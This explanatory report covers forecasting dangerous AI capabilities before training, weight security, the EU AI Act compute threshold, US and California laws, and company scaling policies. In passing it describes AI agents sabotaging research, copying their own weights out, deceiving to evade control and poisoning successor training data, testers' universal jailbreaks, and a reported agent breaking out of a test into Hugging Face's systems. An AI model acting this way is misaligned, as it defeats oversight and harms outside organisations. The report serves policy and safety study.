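# Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities before a model is trained

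## Why safeguards must be planned before a model exists

Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities means estimating, before a developer trains an AI model, what harmful things it will be able to do. The forecasts concern the most capable general-purpose models, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train on very large bodies of text and other data. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of dangerous capabilities: letting a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, attacking computer systems on a catastrophic scale, and evading human control through deception. Developers and governments want early notice of such capabilities because some of the protections against them take longer to build than the model.

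Companies' safety policies make this harder because they tie safeguards to capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which particular safeguards become due. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set such thresholds, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes, and crossing one triggers stronger security and tighter control over release. The policies require protection Y to be in place if a model can do X, but nobody can measure whether a model can do X until it exists. Explaining a revision of its policy in February 2026, Anthropic described the original as an attempt to deal with risks that do not exist when the policy is written but could emerge rapidly.

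### Protections that take longer than a training run

The slowest safeguard to build is probably protection of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that hold its abilities. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would want them. It cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Someone who steals the weights pays only the running costs and can use the model without restrictions or monitoring.

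RAND described five levels of security, from SL1, which stops amateurs, to SL5, which could plausibly stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The first two levels consist mostly of commercial products and ordinary good practice. By SL4 a company can no longer rely on software alone for its critical protections and may have to change how it sets up data centres. At SL5 it keeps the model's weights, except for those in production use, on a network with no outside connection. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that some of the work might take years. It advised organisations that need several levels quickly to start the slow measures at once, alongside the easy ones. Some of the experts it interviewed thought the SL3 measures would hold against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

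Sella Nevo, who worked on the RAND study, wrote a year later in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that if American security came to depend on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would still be years away from being able to do it. In the talk *Security* (2025), a co-lead of a cross-industry task force of about 40 people said it aimed to make SL5 possible for US laboratories within three years. Training a frontier model can take several months, so a company that starts building this protection when the finished model fails a test has started years late. The gap is smaller for protection against ordinary criminals, which requires much less.

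Safeguards against misuse need repeated testing and repair. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers. The testers found several ways past the safeguards, including universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat them across many topics), and the companies then strengthened their defences. The supply of skilled people is also a bottleneck. RAND's middle level already calls for security staff with experience of state-backed hackers, and Anderljung and colleagues warn that industry can more easily capture a regulator that is short of expertise.

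### METR's argument: the danger starts before release

METR's January 2025 post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that safeguards ready only on release day could come too late. METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and like other outside testers and company policies, it had focused on testing shortly before release. That timing suits cars, toys and medicines, which mainly endanger the customer, but a powerful model can harm people who never use it, merely because a company possesses it or runs it in-house.

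Testing a model just before release cannot prevent harm that happens earlier. Before then, thieves may steal the weights, or the algorithmic secrets needed to train a similar model. Employees may misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little human direction, may pursue goals that nobody intended. METR's examples are sabotaging further AI research and copying their own weights out of the company's hardware, and it adds that agents could pursue unintended goals even during training.

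METR also points out that the risk from using a model is easier to reverse than the risk of its theft. A company can end the first by withdrawing the model from the public or stopping its staff from using it. Stopping a training run does not end the risk of theft, because the weights still exist. Deleting them would, but a company that has just spent a hundred million dollars on them has strong reasons not to. METR asks developers to forecast what future models will be able to do, to avoid building models that their safeguards cannot handle, and at the very least to test before widespread internal use. It would keep pre-release testing, which it regards as likely necessary but insufficient.

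METR explains how harm could come about but does not estimate how likely theft or sabotage is. The argument matters only for models capable of serious damage, so judging whether it applies to a particular training run requires a forecast of what the resulting model will be able to do.

### From planning to release

Before training a large model, the developer decides how much compute to use (the number of arithmetic operations, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP) and sets aside the chips to supply it. At that point, the developer can test only smaller models, and there are no new weights to steal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that government involvement begin at this stage, first with notice of planned runs and perhaps later with a requirement to show that a run is acceptably safe. It notes that such runs are long and expensive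 and follow much planning and internal checking, which suggests that companies could fit a risk assessment into work they already do. In a survey of 51 experts cited by Anderljung and colleagues, 94% somewhat or strongly agreed that leading laboratories should assess risks before training.

Pretraining comes next. The model learns to predict the next token across its training data, and the developer tracks its loss, which is its average error in predicting text it has not seen. Companies commonly save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints, to see how training is going. A team can test these copies, but someone could also steal them, so the risk of theft begins months before the product is finished. RAND lists training as the first of five settings in which weights need protection. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that regulators might require tests partway through training,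 so that a dangerous ability that appears early does not leak or grow stronger unnoticed.

In post-training, the developer trains the pretrained model further to make it usable, partly through reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for successful outputs). Improvements increasingly come from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. That article is a news account of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review written with guidance from over 100 independent experts. A forecast that stops at the end of pretraining leaves out the improvements from post-training.

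Testing at this stage depends on elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to bring out the most a model can do. Telling a language model to think step by step improves its problem-solving, and a model with a calculator, a search engine and a few examples does much better than the same model unaided. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers did not try hard enough to bring it out.

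Companies often start using a model internally before anyone outside has seen it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) uses the term "internal deployment" for the use of an AI system within the company that develops it. Charnock and colleagues focus more narrowly on models that do privileged work such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining the company's infrastructure. They cite Anthropic's statement that its staff widely used Mythos, one of its most capable models, in the later stages of its development. Anthropic's self-reported figure for the average productivity gain from Mythos Preview is a factor of four. A compromised or misaligned model doing privileged work could put exploitable flaws into code or poison its successor's training data, and outsiders would have little chance of noticing. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that visible problems in released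 products, by contrast, attract public scrutiny, and companies often respond with improvements.

Release gives a model many more users, and they find things the developer missed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that a developer must release a model to a million people before discovering some of what it can do. Release can also be hard to control. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week people had posted the weights on several websites. Some capabilities are therefore still unknown at release, when it is too late for some safeguards to work.

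### What a forecast can be about

People who say they can or cannot predict AI capabilities are often talking about different quantities. A forecast about a planned model can concern its training compute, the loss it will reach, its score on some test, or the real-world harm it could enable. Each of these is more uncertain than the one before.

Training compute is the easiest input to predict because the developer chooses it. The run may stop early or go on longer than planned, and outsiders have to estimate, but the developer has a good figure before training starts. That is presumably part of why regulators use training compute as a proxy for capability. The proxy is rough because better data or a new algorithm can produce a stronger model from the same number of operations. Charnock and colleagues also note that extra compute at the time of use can raise a model's abilities far beyond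 what its training compute would suggest.

Predicting loss requires a scaling law, a formula that relates loss to compute, model size or quantity of data. Researchers fit the formula to smaller models and can extrapolate from it because loss has tended to fall smoothly as all of these grow. Extrapolating adds uncertainty, because the curve may not continue beyond the range in which anyone has checked it, and the large run may differ from the small ones in its data or methods.

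Scores on downstream tasks, which are the tasks researchers test a model on other than predicting text, are even harder to forecast than loss. Loss is an average over many kinds of text, so a small change in it can hide a large change in one skill. Anderljung and colleagues list modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi as skills that improved suddenly in language models while overall performance improved smoothly, though they acknowledge a debate about whether these jumps are real. Part of the effect can come from how a test counts success. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model must get every one right, and its chance of success on each step is independent of the others. At 80% reliability per step it completes the task about 11% of the time, and at 95% about 60%, so steady progress on the steps looks like a sudden jump in the task score. The score also depends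 on post-training and elicitation, and a forecaster working before the training run has to guess at both.

Harm is the hardest thing for a developer to compute, because it depends on who gets access to the model, what else they need, and how well others defend themselves. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of copywriting, which can help a company prepare internal messages or help a propagandist spread disinformation. The developer cannot know how the model will be used while building it. A model that helps design a pathogen is less dangerous if the firms that synthesise DNA screen their orders. A model that is good at finding software flaws might help defenders more than attackers if defenders can find and patch the flaws first.

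The thresholds that matter for policy are usually defined in terms of harm or something close to it. Whether a model allows a non-expert to make a biological weapon, for example, depends on people and materials as well as the model. The evidence available before training is limited to compute and predicted loss, so even a very accurate loss forecast may do little to show whether a model will cross a threshold.

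### Missed warnings and false alarms

A forecaster can fail to warn of a capability that later appears (a missed warning) or warn of one that does not appear by the stated time (a false alarm). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls policymakers' version of this problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

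If forecasting misses a dangerous capability, the developer ends up with a dangerous model behind protections meant for a weaker one. Its staff may already be using the model, and if someone has copied the weights, no later safeguard can get the copies back. As a partial remedy, Nevo proposes small, highly secure facilities that could run a model but not pretrain one. In an emergency, a developer could move a model there after discovering, once training is over, that it needs more protection.

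False alarms waste money and time and hold up useful work. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars. Strict limits on access to model weights slow researchers, and RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would most reduce productivity and collaboration. Anderljung and colleagues, who favour regulation, warn that premature rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology, strengthen incumbents and burden safety research.

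How certain a forecast needs to be depends on the action it would prompt. Let *p* be the probability that the capability appears, *M* the loss from being unprepared if it does, and *F* the loss from preparing if it doesn't. If preparation would fully prevent the harm, it is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If *M* is nine times as large as *F*, preparation breaks even at a 10% chance. Nobody has a trustworthy figure for *M* for an unprecedented catastrophe, but the formula shows why a forecast too weak to justify cancelling a training run might still justify hiring a security team. Nevo's advice to develop the security tools now and decide later whether to deploy them is appealing because it lowers *F*.

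A fair test of forecasters must count both missed warnings and false alarms, because someone who always sounds the alarm never misses anything. According to *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), forecasters should state in advance when a capability will arrive and how uncertain their estimate is. The test should then measure lead time (how far ahead the warning came) while holding the false-alarm rate to a fixed limit, and it should include training runs in which the capability never arrives. Lead time matters as much as being right, because some safeguards take much longer to prepare than others. A correct warning one month before a model can help build a weapon may be enough to delay the release, but it counts as a missed warning if the safeguard is a secure data centre that takes three years to build.

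## What laws require before and during training

Laws on frontier models mostly require developers to forecast how much compute a training run will use. Among the laws and orders described here, only the European rules call for a forecast of what a developer's models will be able to do. Compute is much easier to forecast than capability, but it is only a rough guide to capability.

### The European compute line

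The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". They must test these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. Under Article 51, a model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models".

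Because nobody can test a model for high-impact capabilities before training it, Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The European Commission can also decide that a model below that threshold has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

*Article 52*, as published by the European Commission, requires a developer to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The second trigger makes this a forecasting duty. If notice were due only once the model had passed 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission would not hear about a large run until it was under way.

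Recital 112, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, supports an early date for when a developer "knows" that a model will pass the compute threshold. Training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the compute in advance, so they can tell before training ends. The European Commission goes further in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Planning and allocation happen before the main pretraining run, so the Commission expects developers to estimate their total compute before that run starts. If the estimate is over the threshold, the two weeks begin. If it is under, the developer should keep tracking its actual and expected compute during and after training, in case later work pushes the total over.

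The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer takes a legal risk by waiting until the middle of a training run to notify the Commission. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and may fine the company.

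The notice should give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the developer arrived at it. The developer does not have to predict a test score or describe any dangerous ability.

### Counting operations that have not happened yet

The guidelines offer two ways to estimate compute, and both work with planned figures as well as measured ones. One starts from the hardware:

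*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Here *C* is the training compute, *N* the number of chips, *L* the length of the run in seconds, *H* the peak number of operations a chip can perform per second, and *U* the share of that peak the developer expects to achieve. A developer that has reserved its chips knows *N* and *H* and can estimate *L* and *U* from earlier runs.

The other method starts from the model:

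*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*P* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. The six is roughly the number of operations needed per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. The European Commission gives this formula for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many large models send each token through only some of their parameters. For those, it makes sense to use the number of active parameters as *P*, because using the total would overstate the compute.

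Developers may use any estimation method they judge accurate to within 30%. The Commission allows this margin partly because developers have to make some estimates before training is complete.

Deciding which operations count is harder. The Commission generally wants developers to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, in particular any that directly updates its parameters. This covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. It also covers the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100.

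Developers do not have to count compute used for safety tests, failed experiments that produced only lessons for staff, or the training of separate reward models (programs that score a model's outputs during reinforcement learning) toward the total. They can also leave out the compute used to train the parent model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. This last exclusion weakens the link between counted compute and capability, because a distilled model may owe much of its ability to its parent's training.

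The Commission acknowledges in the guidelines that training compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities. It uses compute because compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily.

The Commission reads "most advanced" in the legal definition as a standard that will change as models improve, but the 10²⁵ compute threshold stays fixed until the Commission amends it. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs of the EU's Code of Practice said they had drafted its safety chapter assuming it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. They thought the threshold might have been appropriate when the Act passed and a handful of models met it, but doubted that it would remain so.

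### Where European rules ask about capability

A developer whose planned model exceeds the threshold can still argue that it should not be placed in the systemic-risk class. Article 52 allows this in exceptional cases, and the developer has to supply the evidence. According to the guidelines, that evidence should include the model's achieved or anticipated capabilities, with actual or forecast results on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), "for example based on scaling analyses". So a company could submit a prediction extrapolated from smaller models, and the Commission says it will take forecast scores into account.

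The law does use capability forecasting here, but narrowly, since only a developer seeking an exemption has to make the forecast. That developer has an incentive to underestimate its model's capabilities, which the Commission has limited in a few ways. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers its argument. Planned safeguards are not grounds for an exemption, because a model with safeguards still poses the underlying risk. After receiving an exemption, the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially or turn out to have been misleading.

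The broader requirement is in the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), whose Safety and Security chapter sets out what companies that sign it agree to do. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show by other adequate means that they comply with the AI Act, and can expect more questions from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

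Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework describing how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. In the framework, the signatory must define risk tiers, which the Code bases on model capabilities, and explain which risks it would accept. It must outline the safeguards needed at each tier and state who in the company is responsible. It must also state whether outsiders, including governments, influence decisions to continue developing or to release a model, and by what process.

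For each risk with defined tiers, Measure 1.1 of the Code requires the company to estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The company may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other companies. It must also justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties. METR (2025) has published a template for such frameworks with a section headed "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

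Unlike the compute notice, this forecast covers the company's future models in general, so a company could predict that it will cross a biological-weapons tier within 18 months without saying which training run will do it. Measure 1.1 does not prescribe a forecasting method or require companies to compare earlier estimates with what happened. The Code also states that information about future developments submitted to the AI Office is subject to change, which is reasonable for a forecast but makes it hard to hold a company accountable for a poor one.

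Under the Code, companies run lighter tests during training at trigger points they choose. They can define these points by elapsed time, training compute or stage of development, among other things. If the results are concerning, companies widen the assessment or carry out a full one. Either way, they must complete a full assessment before the model goes on the market.

The deadlines leave a new entrant little time. A signatory must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. Once a model is on the market, the signatory must reassess the framework at least every 12 months and consider how it expects to develop and use its models over the following year.

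### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, test models itself, require safeguards, and restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it prefers to start with informal technical talks with developers and keep its formal powers in reserve.

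The European Commission used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act within weeks of gaining them. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes one set of requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. No request reported so far concerns a late notification or a faulty compute estimate.

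The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Both companies had admitted that their models attacked other organisations during tests. In July, for example, an OpenAI agent broke out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) thought the Commission had not publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents before.

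These cases have exposed a disagreement about whether the Act covers models before release. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore think it does not apply to the test incidents. A Commission official disagreed, arguing that the Act can apply when a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. Hardwareluxx adds that the Commission had so far only asked for information, and had not established a breach or imposed a penalty.

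In its guidelines on the EU AI Act, the European Commission treats a model's life as beginning with the main pretraining run and expects developers to manage its risks from then on. But the Act defines a "provider" partly as someone who places a model on the market. The Commission's reading is workable for a company that intends to sell its model in Europe, since release will eventually bring the model under the Act. It is less clear what the Commission could do about a model that a company trains outside Europe and keeps for its own use.

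### The American record

The United States had a federal duty to report planned training runs before the EU did. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report ongoing or planned training of powerful "dual-use" models, describe how they protected the training process and model weights, and share the results of safety tests. The order defined these models by their potential for serious harm, but until the Commerce Department set technical conditions, the duty applied above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

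California came close to requiring safeguards before training with Senate Bill 1047, which would have covered models that used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. Before starting, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol. When safeguards take a long time to build, this works better than requiring a notice, because the protections have to exist before there are any weights to steal. The developer would have needed to forecast only compute and cost to know that the duties applied.

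An early version of the bill went further, requiring developers to forecast a specific model's capabilities before training it. They would have had to determine whether they could reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability, with a margin for safety. Developers who could do so would have avoided most of the bill's duties. Lawmakers removed this provision before passing the bill in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the final version.

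A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), calls SB 1047 the stricter version of it. The text of SB 53, reproduced in the online collection AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or has begun training one. The compute test covers a developer that "has used, or intends to use" more than 10²⁶ operations, including those for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

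Most of the safety duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they address that risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company.

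A company that meets the revenue test and begins its first large training run must have a framework from that point, but it does not have to tell the state about the run. Its report on a model is due when it releases that model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries could give officials some warning before release, but only about models that already exist.

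From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of who is covered. The department must consider how far a company can determine before training whether the law applies to it, and should aim for earlier determinations where possible. It must also look for simple definitions that outsiders can verify. All of these criteria favour definitions based on compute over those based on predicted capability.

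New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

### One training run under two laws

Suppose a company plans a model with 4 × 10¹¹ active parameters and intends to train it on 3 × 10¹³ tokens. The estimate for pretraining is:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

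This is about seven times the European threshold. The run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after roughly 14% of the tokens, and even a 30% error in the estimate would leave the total well above the threshold. If the model had 2 × 10¹² total parameters and the company mistakenly used that number, it would report 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the correct figure.

Suppose also that the company has 50,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and achieves 40% of that peak. Pretraining would take about 42 days, and the model would pass the European threshold on the sixth day. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company must notify within two weeks of making its estimate, which it must do before training. If it makes the estimate months ahead, it must also notify months ahead, but if it waits until the last day before training, it could still notify two weeks into the run. If the two weeks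 ran from the day the model passed the threshold instead, the company could wait until day 20, almost halfway through training.

At 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, pretraining alone would not make this a frontier model in California. But if the company then spends half as much compute again on reinforcement learning, the total becomes:

1.5 × (7.2 × 10²⁵) = 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is just over California's threshold. A company that plans the reinforcement learning from the beginning is a frontier developer when pretraining starts, because it intends to use that much compute. If it decides on the extra training only later, and has no other frontier model, it becomes a frontier developer when it makes that decision.

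The California forecast is also less certain than the European one. With a 30% error either way, the total could be between 7.6 × 10²⁵ and 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which means it could fall above or below California's threshold. The calculation is simple, but it depends on the company's post-training plans, which may change once the company has seen the pretrained model.

### Compute forecasts and capability forecasts

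The table sets out the duties that bear on training, including those no longer or never in force.

| Law or rule | What triggers it | When the duty falls due | What the developer must do | Forecast involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notification | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Within two weeks of passing the line or knowing the model will pass it | Report estimated compute and the method used | Compute |
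| EU AI Act, request for exemption | Developer disputes the systemic-risk label | With the notification | Give evidence, including actual or forecast benchmark results | Capability |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatory has a model in the systemic-risk class | Within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before release | Confirm a framework with risk tiers, safeguards and estimated dates for exceeding the highest tier reached | Capability |
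| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for mainly biological sequence data | During planning and training | Report training plans, security measures and test results | Compute |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in training cost | Before training | Put security, a shutdown capability and a safety protocol in place | Compute and cost |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, used or intended; most safety duties also require $500 million in revenue | From the start of training, with a report at release | Publish a framework and report on risks, including those from internal use | Compute |

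The two kinds of forecast give very different amounts of warning. A compute notice may reach the regulator only around the start of a training run that lasts a few months. That is enough time to ask questions and arrange tests, but far too little to build the strongest security for model weights, which could take years. The tier estimates in the Code could give years of notice, because a company has to make them before it has planned the model they concern. But each company defines its own tiers, so different companies' estimates may not forecast the same event.

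## Company commitments triggered by capability

The approach in Europe's Code of Practice comes from safety policies that AI companies wrote for themselves. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies, and treats them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European rules.

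Most of the policies contain if-then commitments, in which a company ties safeguards to a capability and promises to delay release or development until those safeguards are in place. A company can make this promise without forecasting anything, but to keep it without a long pause, it has to start on the safeguards early.

### From tripwire to pause

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea in 2023 and explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. His main example is a model that can advise people on making chemical and biological weapons. He argues that a skilled person could make some of these weapons on a modest budget, but few people have the skill and even fewer of them want to use it that way. A model that could replace an expert adviser would remove much of the protection that comes from so few people having the skill. Karnofsky acknowledges that experts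 disagree about how easy biological weapons are to make.

The rule starts with a tripwire, his term for a capability that calls for stronger safeguards. Here the tripwire is the ability to give a malicious person enough coaching to have a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10%) of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He has in mind someone with a college education but no deep expertise, who can spend perhaps $50,000 and six months on the attempt.

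The company then needs to test whether a model has reached the capability that triggers its commitment. Ideally, it would give people without expertise the model and basic equipment, ask them to make a weapon, and compare them with a group that had only search engines and textbooks. Nobody can run that experiment safely. A laboratory could approximate it with a harmless organism that is about as hard to work with, but this is slow and expensive. Most tests in 2024 were much easier, such as sets of questions about chemistry and biology. A model that answers them badly probably can't replace an expert, but one that answers them well might not be able to either.

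Easy tests therefore become less useful as models improve. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes "limit evals" for that stage, the hardest tests that a company could run in practice. In one, the model would guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If the model succeeded, Karnofsky proposes that the company assume a strong possibility that it has the tripwire capability, since no practical test could then rule it out.

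The Carnegie Endowment primer describes an experiment that researchers can run before a model exists. They let one group of novices consult a human expert by text chat and compare them with a second group of novices who have no expert. They can then learn which steps are hardest and where advice helps most, and so what a future model would have to do well. They can also check whether the feared route to a weapon is realistic.

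If a model has the tripwire capability, the company may release it only in ways that reliably stop a determined person from getting the advice. It must also store the weights where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A company that can't do both should not release the model or even keep it. Karnofsky thinks this probably means pausing development once there are signs that the tripwire is near.

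He also argues that people who disagree about when dangerous capabilities will arrive can agree on such a rule. Those who expect them soon can expect important safeguards soon, and those who expect them late or never can expect the rule to require little beyond testing. This seems right about the rule itself, but it doesn't settle when to start preparing. People who expect the tripwire in two years will not agree with people who expect it in twenty on whether to hire a large security team now.

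Under the rule, a company that expects to have a model with the tripwire capability in *N* years has *N* years to make its restrictions resistant to jailbreaks and its storage secure. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that its security team, among others, had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time.

### The arithmetic of a safety buffer

Safeguards take time to put in place, so companies can act when a test result is still well below the threshold. The gap between that result and the threshold is the safety buffer, and its size depends on how fast models are improving.

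Take a threshold expressed as a time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that a model completes at a stated success rate. If the horizon doubles at a steady pace, the company must start work when it reaches:

*S* = *H* / 2^(*L*/*d*)

Suppose a company needs 12 months to put safeguards in place, and its models' time horizon doubles every four months. The horizon will double three times while the company works, so it must start when the horizon is one eighth of the threshold that requires the safeguards. For a threshold of 32 hours, that is 4 hours. If the horizon doubles every seven months instead, the company can wait until it reaches about 10 hours.

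The company has to choose *d*, the assumed doubling time, before it knows the true one. If *d* is wrong, the time the company actually has is *L* multiplied by the true doubling time and divided by *d*.

| Doubling time assumed | True doubling time | Horizon when work starts | Time until 32 hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 4 hours | 12 months | Safeguards on time |
| 5 months | 4 months | 6.1 hours | 9.6 months | 2.4 months late |
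| 7 months | 4 months | 9.8 hours | 6.9 months | 5.1 months late |
| 4 months | 7 months | 4 hours | 21 months | 9 months early |

A company that assumed a doubling time of seven months when it was actually four would need to pause for about five months. If it didn't pause, its models would have a time horizon of about 78 hours, well over twice the threshold, by the time the safeguards were ready.

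Infrequent testing also uses up the buffer. If the company tests every six months, a model could pass the starting point just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. The company therefore has to plan for 18 months instead of 12, which lowers the starting point from 4 hours to about 1.4 when the horizon doubles every four months. Weak elicitation has a similar effect, because testers who bring out only half of a model's true horizon see the warning one doubling late.

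A company can protect itself against these errors by starting earlier, but then it has to extrapolate further, and the trend has more time to change. The calculation also assumes the company knows where the threshold lies on the scale it is measuring. The 32-hour figure is only an illustration. Companies usually define their thresholds by what a model could help someone do, and there is no agreed way to convert that into hours.

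### Anthropic's move from multiples to judgement

Anthropic's first policy had a numerical buffer measured in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. According to the passage quoted in the Carnegie Endowment primer, Anthropic would retest after every fourfold increase in effective compute and aimed for its tests to trigger at least a factor of six below the level of concern.

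If a model only just avoids triggering the tests, effective compute will have grown fourfold by the next round, and a further 1.5-fold increase would reach the level of concern. Anthropic intended the buffer to let training continue safely while it ran the tests. If a model triggered the tests and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training.

How long the buffer lasts again depends on the rate of growth. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the example of effective compute growing ninefold a year. At that rate, the full factor of six lasts about ten months and the remaining 1.5 about two. Two months may be enough to finish a set of tests, but not to build a safeguard that takes a year. The original buffer therefore protected Anthropic against overshooting during testing, and Anthropic relied on planning ahead or pausing for everything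 else.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024, saying the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. In a review published at the same time, Anthropic disclosed that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but thought quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

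Anthropic kept the fourfold retest in that revision. It also lengthened the interval for retesting from three months of accumulated post-training improvements to six, because the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. Testers now had to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change their results. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped another forward-looking promise, which was to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one, explaining that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into such levels.

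Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in version 3.0, in February 2026. Under version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, its commitments mainly follow a schedule. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report covering its models' capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk. It publishes an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

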